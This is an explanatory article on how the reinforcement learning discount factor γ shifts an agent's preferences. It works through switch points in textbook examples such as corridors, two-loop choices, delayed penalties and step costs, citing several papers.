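# How the choice of discount factor changes what a reinforcement learning agent prefers

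## What the discount factor does

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings in more total reward. Most agents give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 written γ (gamma). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

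Changing the discount factor γ can change what an agent does, even if the environment and rewards stay the same. With a low enough γ, an agent that used to wait for a large reward may take a small immediate one instead. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the discounted sum of rewards to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and David Blackwell in 1962, and call it the most popular objective in the field.

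### A corridor with one prize

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a toy world of five cells in a column, small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and moves one cell up or down at each step. The run ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The cell that the agent occupies is the state, and "up" and "down" are the actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go down". A policy may also choose at random, with fixed probabilities for each action. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. In the corridor every move succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

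"Markov" adds the condition that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The corridor meets this condition. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that fails it because its state is a single camera image. The image leaves out the robot's speed, so the same image and action can lead to different places.

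### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, each weighted by its discount:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

The discounted return from the start of a run is the sum of γᵗ rₜ over all steps t, where γ is the discount factor and rₜ is the reward at step t. The current step's reward counts in full, and a reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ.

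Chance may affect the outcome, so the theory works with averages. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards. If the middle cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the top, cell 3 lies next to the prize. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always go down", cell 3 has value 1, cell 2 has value 0.9 and cell 1 has value 0.81. In cell 2, the action "down" is worth 0.9. The action "up" adds two moves, because the agent has to return to cell 2, so it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Saying that an agent prefers one action to another means only that the first has the higher value.

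Under the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the average value of the next state. For a fixed policy, the same equation holds with the policy's choice of action in place of the maximum. V(s′) accounts for all later rewards, so γ sets how much they count relative to the immediate reward.

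When γ is 0, the agent counts only immediate reward. In the corridor, "down" from cell 3 is still worth 1, but every action in the other cells is worth 0, so an agent in cell 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. This is the extreme case of a short-sighted (or myopic) agent, one whose discount factor is so small that it gives up larger later rewards. Bista illustrates the danger with a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a crowd of users earns reward immediately, while flying off to recharge earns nothing for a while but lets the mission continue.

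For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, "down" is the best action in all three cells. Changing γ changes the values but not the best action, because the corridor has only one reward. The best action can depend on γ only if there is a competing reward, such as a smaller one at the top end.

### Three readings of γ

The same arithmetic supports three different accounts of what γ stands for, and they don't point to the same number.

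The most familiar explanation of γ is that it expresses a preference for early reward. Economists discount money in the same way, and Dewanto and Gallagher give the equivalent interest rate as (1 − γ)/γ per step, which is roughly 1% for γ = 0.99 and roughly 11% for γ = 0.9. This preference gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

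With weights of the form γᵗ, the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them, so a plan that ranks highest today still ranks highest when the time comes to carry it out, provided nothing unexpected has happened. People may discount differently. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, mentions the argument from psychology and economics that people discount a reward more for a day's delay now than for a day's delay far in the future.

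The stopping account doesn't assume that the agent is impatient. Suppose that every reward counts equally, but the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that it is still running t steps from now is γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it ends is the sum of γᵗ rₜ, which is the discounted return. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it a mistake to think of the discounted problem as having an infinite horizon. On this view, the horizon is finite and its length is random.

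This account is useful because it lets a designer calculate γ from facts about the world. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ ≈ 0.999998, which is much closer to 1 than the 0.9 in the corridor example. But the calculation assumes a constant risk of stopping, and a robot that walks along the edge of a staircase raises its own risk. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a single γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on the states or actions.

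On the purely mathematical account, γ keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. If one agent earns 1 per step forever and another earns 2, both undiscounted sums are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the agents. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. More generally, if no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no return exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* rejects this as an interpretation, on the ground that it gives no insight into what γ means. The complaint seems fair. Any γ below 1 makes the sum finite, 0.5 as much as 0.9999, so the argument cannot tell a designer which to pick. (Whether γ belongs to the task at all, or only to the algorithm, is a dispute of its own.)

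Discounting does help with computation, though. Value iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process, starts from a guess at V and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. As Murphy explains, each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times what it was. Giving distant rewards more weight therefore takes more computing time. At γ = 0.9, seven passes are enough to halve the error, while at γ = 0.99 the same guarantee takes 69.

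### When γ may equal 1

With γ = 1, the agent does not discount future rewards. This is valid when the task ends, such as a board game, a trip through a maze, or any problem with a known number of steps. The sum of rewards is then finite because it has finitely many terms.

Sometimes γ = 1 also matches the designer's goal better. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks at agents that earn a reward for meeting a goal, in episodes that end as soon as they succeed or fail. Discounting makes such an agent prefer early success, even when the probability of success is the same. A designer who only wants to maximise that probability can set γ = 1. If every episode instead runs for the same fixed number of steps and gives a reward only at the end, any γ above 0 produces the same ranking of policies, because it multiplies all their returns by the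 same amount.

The corridor shows that an agent with γ = 1 may never finish, even when an ending is possible. "Up" and "down" from cell 2 tie at a value of 1, because the agent can still reach the prize either way. Murphy remarks that the values then provide no short-term guidance. An agent that breaks the tie by going up from cell 2, and then goes down from cell 1, moves back and forth between the two cells forever and collects nothing, although every move has the highest available value. Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 removes the tie.

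In a task that goes on indefinitely, γ = 1 generally can't be used because the sum of rewards may grow without limit. The usual alternatives are to set γ below 1 or to maximize the average reward, which is the long-run reward per step and needs no discount factor.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

Small differences between values of γ close to 1 make a large difference to behavior. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), makes these differences easier to see. It roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and also the average lifetime in steps if 1 − γ is interpreted as the probability of stopping at each step. The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ steps, is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight.

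| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

A reward 100 steps away has to be about 1.1 to match a reward of 1 now at γ = 0.999, about 2.7 at γ = 0.99, and nearly 38,000 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, a reward that far away is negligible in practice.

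Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a share ε (the tolerance) of the weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The 95% column in the table uses ε = 0.05, which makes the horizon around three times as long as 1/(1 − γ), at least for γ near 1.

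These figures all count steps, so the horizon in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, an agent acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives it a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. If the agent acted twice as often with the same γ, its horizon would shrink to one second. To keep the discount per second unchanged, γ would have to increase to √0.95, or about 0.975.

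### Gradual fading and a hard limit

Another way to limit the weight of future rewards is to count the next H rewards in full and ignore the rest. With H = 100, the weights sum to 100, the same total as with a discount factor of 0.99, but the hard limit ignores any reward that comes even one step too late, however large it is. Discounting still gives a reward 500 steps away a weight of about 0.0066, so a reward of 200 at that distance outweighs a reward of 1 now.

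A hard limit on the number of steps can approximate discounting over an infinite horizon if the limit is large enough. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, stopping the discounted sum after τ steps loses at most γ^τ r_max/(1 − γ). With rewards no larger than 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, this bound requires 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99, many times the effective horizon in both cases.

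A fixed deadline and a constant γ also call for different kinds of policy. With a fixed deadline, the best action generally depends on how many steps remain. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. With a constant γ and no deadline, the agent weighs future rewards the same way from every step. Bista notes that, under standard assumptions, at least one optimal policy then uses the same rule at every step.

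Letting the limit move with the agent, so that it always plans for the next H steps, removes the deadline but can make the agent postpone a reward forever. In an example from Hutter, an agent can wait or collect a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k at step k, so the reward starts at 0 and rises through 1/2 and 2/3 towards 1. With a fixed deadline, the agent waits until the last step and collects nearly the full reward. With a moving limit of two steps or more, the best plan is always to collect at the end of the window, which moves forward with each step, so the agent never collects. With a constant discount factor, it does. At γ = 0.9 the discounted reward peaks at step 4, so the agent collects 0.75 then, although a longer wait would have earned it almost 1. Raising γ lengthens the wait, but Hutter points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

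## Two-action examples in which the preferred action changes

When the agent can choose between the corridor's reward and a smaller, earlier one, the preferred action can depend on the discount factor γ. The preference changes at a switch point, a value of γ at which the two actions are equally good. In small examples, a few lines of algebra give the exact switch point.

### Two loops of equal length

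A common classroom example is Exercise 3.22 in the reinforcement learning textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The agent starts in a top state and goes left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0 on the next move, while going right gives 0 and then 2. In both cases, the second move returns the agent to the top state, where it chooses again, and the process never ends. Students have to find the best policy for γ = 0, γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

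"Always left" brings in 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while "always right" brings in 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The worked solution in *mdp ex 3 22* (2019) writes one Bellman equation for each policy, covering a full trip around the loop:

V_left = 1 + γ(0 + γ V_left)

V_right = 0 + γ(2 + γ V_right)

The first line says that the agent collects 1 now and 0 one step later. After two steps it is back at the top, where the same value awaits it with a weight of γ². Collecting the V terms on one side gives V_left(1 − γ²) = 1 and V_right(1 − γ²) = 2γ, so:

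V_left = 1/(1 − γ²)

V_right = 2γ/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Value of "always left" | Value of "always right" | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | either |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | right |

The two formulas have the same denominator, so only the numerators, 1 and 2γ, need comparing. The agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when γ is above 0.5.

Near the switch point, a small change in γ changes the values only slightly but reverses the agent's choice. At γ = 0.49, left is worth 1.316 and right 1.290. At γ = 0.51, left is worth 1.352 and right 1.379. The gap is less than 0.03 in both cases, but the agent with γ = 0.51 always goes right and earns twice as much reward per step in the long run as the agent with γ = 0.49.

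At γ = 0.5, an agent that switches between left and right does as well as one that always makes the same choice. *Worksheet #3* (2023), from a reinforcement learning course, adds a case in which the agent goes left five times, then right five times, and so on. This isn't a policy in the sense used here, because the choice depends on the agent's past as well as its state. But each trip around either loop is worth 1 when it starts, so this pattern also has a value of 1.33.

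Another question on the worksheet is whether the best policy stays the same if every reward r becomes αr + β. It does if α is positive and the task never ends, because scaling by α multiplies every value by α, and adding β raises every value by β/(1 − γ). If every reward in Exercise 3.22 were 1 higher, left would give 2 and then 1, right would give 1 and then 3, and the switch point would still be 0.5. The ratio of the two actions' largest rewards would change, but the switch point depends on the difference between the actions' rewards at each step.

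### One reward now or a larger one later

In Exercise 3.22, the agent in effect chooses between 1 now and 2 one step later. More generally, suppose it can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after k more steps, and nothing else differs. The later reward is worth γᵏR at the moment of choice, so the agent waits if γᵏR exceeds r. Setting the two equal gives the switch point:

γ* = (r/R)^(1/k)

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a rule equivalent to the formula above for decisions in biology, economics and machine learning. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, which for a reinforcement learning agent is −ln γ. A reward that doubles over ten steps grows by about 7.2% per step, so the agent waits if γ is above 1/1.072, or about 0.933.

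| Size of the later reward | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1.1r | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.9990 | 0.99990 |
| R = 2r | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.9993 |
| R = 10r | 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.977 | 0.9977 |
| R = 100r | 0.01 | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.9954 |

A reward's delay affects the agent's preference much more than its size does. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits one step for a doubled reward, but not 100 steps for a reward 100 times as large. To wait 100 steps, an agent needs an effective horizon of about 145 steps if the reward is doubled and about 22 steps if it is multiplied by 100, so making the larger reward 50 times bigger shortens the required horizon by a factor of only 6.5.

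When the delay k is long, the effective horizon at the switch point is roughly k/ln(R/r), so it depends on the reward ratio only through a logarithm. Doubling the delay doubles the horizon the agent needs to prefer the larger reward. To keep that horizon unchanged, the designer would have to square R/r, for example from 10 to 100.

The same arithmetic gives the longest wait that an agent accepts. Each doubling of the later reward lengthens this wait by one half-life. At γ = 0.99, where the half-life is about 69 steps, an agent waits up to 68 steps for twice the reward, 229 steps for ten times and 458 steps for 100 times.

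With a constant γ, delaying both rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $1 at step t and $1.10 one step later. The agent prefers the $1.10 if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, whatever the value of t. Under hyperbolic discounting, a rule that psychologists use to describe people and animals, the preference can depend on t. If a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), the agent takes the $1 when it is available immediately, because waiting one step would halve the weight. The two offers tie when the $1 is nine steps away, and the agent prefers the $1.10 when the $1 is further off. Such an agent can plan to wait for the $1.10 and then switch to the $1 as it gets closer.

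If the rewards are uncertain, r and R stand for expected rewards, at least for an agent that maximizes expected return. In a grid world that Moghimi and colleagues designed, the nearest target gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, and the next one gives 70 or 0 with equal probability but takes two more steps to reach. The expected rewards are 20 and 35, so the switch point is (20/35)^(1/2), or about 0.756. At γ = 0.8, the nearer target is worth 16.0 and the further one 17.9.

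### Choosing again at every step

An agent may also choose at every step between collecting a reward and waiting for it to grow. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that if the reward grows by a constant percentage, there is no best moment to collect. With growth of 3% per step, the preferred action switches at γ = 1/1.03, or about 0.971. An agent with a lower γ collects immediately and gets the smallest reward available, while an agent with a higher γ always prefers to wait and so never collects.

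A reward that grows by a fixed amount avoids this problem. Suppose the reward is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second, and so on. Waiting one more step doubles a reward of 1 but adds only 10% to a reward of 10, and the growth rate keeps falling until the discount outweighs it. The agent then collects after about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. As in Hutter's example, a higher γ only makes the agent wait longer.

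### The trap and the jackpot

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives a "jackpot" of 200 four steps later. The value of the right branch is therefore 200γ⁴.

| γ | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 25.92 |
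| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 |

The paper puts the change of preference at γ = 0.5, but under its own values the agent already prefers the jackpot there, by 12.50 to 10. The exact switch point is (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473, so an agent with γ = 0.48 goes right, although the paper places it on the left. The rounding doesn't affect the argument, which needs only that the preference changes somewhere.

The formula applies only when taking one reward means losing the other. Samiei and colleagues also describe versions in which the agent can collect both. If the jackpot stays available, picking up the nearby reward first can be more efficient because the agent doesn't have to walk back for it later. If the jackpot disappears after a time limit, the agent has to collect it first. A designer who sees an agent take the small reward can't conclude from this alone that the agent is short-sighted, since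 it may be on its way to the large one.

### Loops of different lengths

Repeating both options did not change the comparison in Exercise 3.22 because both loops take two steps. If one loop is shorter, the agent can collect that loop's reward more often, and the comparison has to include the extra rewards.

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes an agent that chooses between a five-step printer loop and a ten-step mail loop. Each loop ends where it began and gives a reward only on its last step. The paper's text gives the rewards as 5 and 10, but it also gives average rewards of 1 and 2 per step, so the mail reward must be 20. A later version under the same title, by Schneckenreither and Moser, has 5 and 20. With a mail reward of 10, both loops would average 1 per step, and the printer loop would be better at every γ strictly between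 0 and 1.

The last step of a five-step loop comes four steps after the first, so the first printer reward has weight γ⁴. The first mail reward has weight γ⁹. Repeating each loop forever gives these values:

V_printer = 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

V_mail = 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), setting the two values equal reduces to 1 + γ⁵ = 4γ⁵. This gives γ⁵ = 1/3, so the preferred action changes at γ = 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803.

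A quicker way to find the threshold is to compare the loops over ten steps, which is enough time for one mail loop or two printer loops. The printer loops give 5 at step 5 and 5 at step 10, while the mail loop gives 20 at step 10. By choosing the mail, the agent gives up 5 at step 5 for an extra 15 at step 10. Putting r = 5, R = 15 and k = 5 into the general formula gives (5/15)^(1/5), which is again 0.803. Comparing only the first reward from each loop, 5 against 20, would give about 0.758, which is too low because it leaves out the second printer reward.

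| γ | Value of the printer loop | Value of the mail loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 |

At γ = 0.8, the printer loop's discounted return is only about 1% higher, but the agent chooses that loop every time. After 1,000 steps, the agent has earned a total reward of 1,000, when it could have earned 2,000.

The starting state can also matter. In an exercise from MIT's *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning Recitation Week #11* (2022), a robot moves along three locations in a row. It can earn 50 per step at the left wall or 200 per step at the right wall, and moving between locations earns nothing. From the left end, staying is worth 50/(1 − γ), and going right is worth 200γ²/(1 − γ) because the robot needs two moves to get there. The two values are equal at γ = (50/200)^(1/2) = 0.5, and going right is better above that.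 At γ = 0.8, staying is worth 250 and going right is worth 640.

From the middle location, the robot is one move from either wall, so right is better for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A robot with γ = 0.4 that starts in the middle goes right and earns 200 per step, while an identical robot that starts at the left end stays there and earns 50 per step. A test that always starts the robot in the middle would not reveal the difference between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

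### A gain now and a penalty later

Discounting shrinks delayed losses in the same way. Suppose an action gives a reward of g now and a larger penalty P after k steps, while the alternative gives neither. The action is worth g − γᵏP, so the agent takes it if γ is below (g/P)^(1/k). This is the earlier formula with the penalty in place of the later reward. For a reward of 1 now and a penalty of 100 after 100 steps, the switch point is again 0.955. At γ = 0.9, the penalty discounts to about 0.0027, so the agent takes the reward.

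The penalty may also come in small amounts over time. In an exercise from aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, an exercise page for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, the agent chooses once, at the start, between up and down, and can then only move right. The exercise compares this to dumping pollutants into a lake, which has an immediate benefit but causes harm for a long time.

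In the version solved in KWARC's *Assignment5*, a problem sheet on Markov decision processes, going up gives a reward of 50, then −1 on each of the next 100 steps. Going down gives −50, then +1 on each of those steps. Without discounting, the rewards total −50 for up and +50 for down. With discounting, the agent goes up if 50 exceeds γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰⁰. The preferred action changes from up to down as γ rises past about 0.9844, an effective horizon of about 64 steps.

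At γ = 0.98, up is worth about 7.5 and down about −7.5, so the agent chooses up and pollutes the lake, taking the 50 and the long run of costs. At γ = 0.99, up is worth about −12.8 and down about 12.8, so it chooses down. The preferred action changes even though both discount factors look high.

With one immediate gain and one later penalty, the preferred action can change at only one discount factor. It can change at more than one when there is a mixture of later gains and losses, as in the hazard fork of Samiei and colleagues.

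Discounting gives an agent a reason to postpone a loss. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, a fixed penalty counts for less the later it comes, so the agent does best to postpone it forever. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the same is true of a growing loss if it always grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, and they compare this to runaway debt. For a debt that grows by 2% per step, the preferred action changes at γ = 1/1.02, or about 0.980. An agent with γ = 0.95 never pays, because each step of delay multiplies the debt's discounted value by 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969, whereas an agent with γ = 0.99 pays immediately.

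### Optimal for the wrong objective

Each of these short-sighted agents is optimal for its own objective. At γ = 0.8, the printer loop has a higher discounted return than the mail loop, so more training would only make the agent choose the printer loop more reliably. If the designer wanted the highest reward per step, the mistake is in the objective the designer specified, not in the agent's learning.

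Schneckenreither notes that in the example of the two loops, the value of γ determines which policy the agent optimizes for. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. Naik and colleagues write that for algorithms that pick the action with the highest discounted value, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

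The printer loop can also be the right choice. Suppose the process has a 20% chance of stopping after each step, which is one interpretation of γ = 0.8. The agent then has about a 41% chance of reaching the first printer reward and a 13% chance of reaching the first mail reward. Its expected total before the process stops is 3.05 with the printer loop and 3.01 with the mail loop, so a designer who wants the largest expected total should prefer the printer loop. Tannira and Bettencourt similarly say that, for people and animals, taking what is available now can be a rational response to a dangerous environment.

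In a small example, a designer can tell whether an unwanted choice comes from a bad objective or bad learning by computing the values of both actions at the agent's γ. If the agent chose the action with the higher value, the objective needs changing. If it chose the one with the lower value, it hasn't learned the best policy.

Learning errors are most likely where the values are close. Schneckenreither and Moser give an example that amounts to Exercise 3.22 with the left reward raised from 1 to 2. Going left now gives 2 and then 0, while going right gives 0 and then 2, so left is better for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, always going left is worth 100.502, and going right once and then always left is worth 100.482. An agent that estimates these values from experience can easily get the order wrong and choose right because of estimation error rather than γ.

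Kaelbling (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, shows that an agent with a reasonable-looking γ can fail to choose the best long-run option. At γ = 0.9, three actions have values of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent chooses the second. At γ = 0.2, it chooses the first. It chooses the third at neither setting, although that action has the highest average reward, 11 per step. Kaelbling advises choosing the objective and its parameters carefully in any application.

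The values match constant rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step that begin after two, five and six steps, respectively. With these rewards, as γ increases, the agent switches from the first action to the second at γ ≈ 0.585 and from the second to the third at γ ≈ 0.909. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 would therefore make it choose the third action, which has the highest average reward.

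## Tasks with costs on the way to a goal

In some tasks the agent receives negative rewards before it reaches a large positive one. Discounting shrinks the distant positive reward more than the early negative ones, so the agent may avoid the task even though its undiscounted rewards add up to more than zero.

### Five payments and a payoff

Suppose the agent can leave now for a reward of 0, or pay 1 on each of five steps and then receive 10. Leaving is worth 0 at every discount factor γ. Going on is worth:

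10γ⁵ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) = 10γ⁵ − (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

The discounted return from continuing to the goal is 5 at γ = 1, 1.81 at γ = 0.9, and −0.08 at γ = 0.8. The agent leaves when γ is below about 0.806.

An agent with γ = 0.8 would finish the task if it started one step closer to the goal. With four steps of reward −1 left instead of five, the discounted return from continuing is 1.14. In general, the agent accepts n steps of reward −1 if the reward after them is larger than (γ⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ).

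| γ | Reward needed for 5 payments | For 20 payments | For 100 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 72.3 | about 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 5.2 | 22.3 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 105 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

A designer can make up for a low γ with a larger reward if the task is short, but the reward needed soon becomes impractically large if the task is much longer than the effective horizon.

### A corridor that the agent never crosses

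The agent above could exit at no cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) shows that discounting can keep an agent from its goal even when reaching the goal is the only way to stop incurring costs.

Their Proposition 3 is about deterministic problems in which every action has a positive cost until the agent stops at the goal. If one policy reaches the goal at a finite total cost and another loops forever, then for some costs and some discount factor, the policy with the lowest discounted cost never reaches the goal. Without discounting, that policy's cost is infinite.

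The proof compares the discounted cost of looping forever with that of reaching the goal. If one round of the loop takes N steps and has a discounted cost of c, looping forever has a cost of c/(1 − γᴺ). Both costs are finite, and one can choose the step costs and γ so that the loop has the lower cost. Hansen (2012) had already warned in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that, with discounting, a policy that cycles forever may have a lower cost than the best policy that is sure to reach the goal.

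Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a corridor of states numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is 5, and each action moves the agent one state left or right. An action in state x costs x + 1, so the cost rises as the agent nears the goal. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 before discounting. Choosing left at state 0 leaves the agent where it is and costs 1 per step, so doing this forever has a discounted total cost of 1/(1 − γ).

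| γ | Discounted cost of staying at 0 forever | Discounted cost of walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.43 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.60 |
| 1 | infinite | 15 |

The two costs are equal at γ ≈ 0.916. For every smaller γ above 0, the agent stays at the start forever. At γ = 0.9, the agent's behavior again depends on where it starts. From state 2 it walks to the goal, but from state 1 it goes back to state 0 and stays there.

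The example depends on the rising costs. If every step cost 1, staying would cost as much per step as walking and would never end, so walking to the goal would have the lower total discounted cost at every γ above 0. The proposition shows that harmful combinations of costs and γ exist, but not how common they are in practice.

### Real costs or a larger discount factor

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that designers should minimize what they call "truecost", an undiscounted sum of costs that represent money or physical quantities such as time, energy and distance. The agent needs a termination action, which lets it stop at the goal and incur no further cost. If the goal is reachable, the lowest total cost is then finite without discounting. They accept that discounting might suit very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but call it dangerous in robotics, where the discounted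 cost can differ greatly from the real cost.

One remedy is to choose a γ close enough to 1. In problems without chance, a sufficient value is easy to calculate. A policy that never reaches the goal incurs at least the smallest step cost, c, on every step, so its discounted cost is at least c/(1 − γ). The best route's discounted cost is at most its undiscounted cost, L. The agent therefore goes to the goal whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is larger than L/c. In the corridor, this means a horizon above 15 steps, or γ above 0.933, which is slightly higher than the exact switch point.

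Georgiev and colleagues concede that a careful choice of γ could prevent the failure. But they regard discounting as an unreliable shortcut, like the potential functions used in robot motion planning, which can trap a robot in a local minimum. They mention minimizing the average cost per step as an alternative.

The reply works if the designer has some idea of the total cost, and any known route to the goal gives an upper limit for L. A γ that looks high can still be too low. In a corridor of the same design with the goal at state 100, the walk takes 100 steps but costs 5,050. The agent sets off only if γ is above about 0.9998, an effective horizon of nearly 5,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, the same as the length of the walk, and the agent stays at the start.

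### What makes an agent hurry

If the only reward comes at the goal and there is no step cost, an undiscounted agent (γ = 1) has no reason to hurry. As in the corridor with one prize, it may put off arriving forever.

A penalty on every step restores the incentive to reach the goal quickly, without discounting. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent arrives, the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the fastest one. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this a minimum-time task and recommend it partly because the problem can be defined without discounting.

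Vasan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. They compared minimum-time training with a reward for touching the target and with a "guiding" reward that also penalized distance from it. In 30 training runs for each version, the minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less evenly, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast when it was large and about twice as fast when it was small. The versions also differed in how episodes ended, so the experiment supports step costs as a practical choice but doesn't isolate the effect of γ.

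Step penalties work only if the agent can't escape them by failing. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and every attempt ends after at most 100 steps, a failed attempt loses at most 100, and an agent that expects to need longer has little reason to try. Vasan and colleagues instead move the arm to a new starting position after a timeout, add a penalty for the reset and keep adding up the penalties. In their example, an agent that times out three times at 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

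### Step costs and goal rewards under discounting

With γ below 1, an agent that pays 1 per step and an agent that receives a single reward at the goal rank their policies in the same way. Let τ be the number of steps to the goal. A reward of 1 on arrival has a discounted value of γ^τ. A cost of 1 on each of the τ steps before it gives:

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)) = −(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ) = γ^τ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ)

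The second return is an affine function of the first. It equals γ^τ multiplied by the positive constant 1/(1 − γ), minus that same constant, so both returns rank policies in the same order. The ranking is also the same when τ is random, because the expected returns are related in the same way. The formula also covers a policy that never reaches the goal, for which γ^τ = 0.

The equivalence between step costs and a goal reward fails if the agent can leave for a return of 0, because it then compares the return from continuing with a fixed number. With step costs alone, every return from continuing is below 0, so the agent leaves immediately. With a goal reward alone, every such return is above 0, so it stays.

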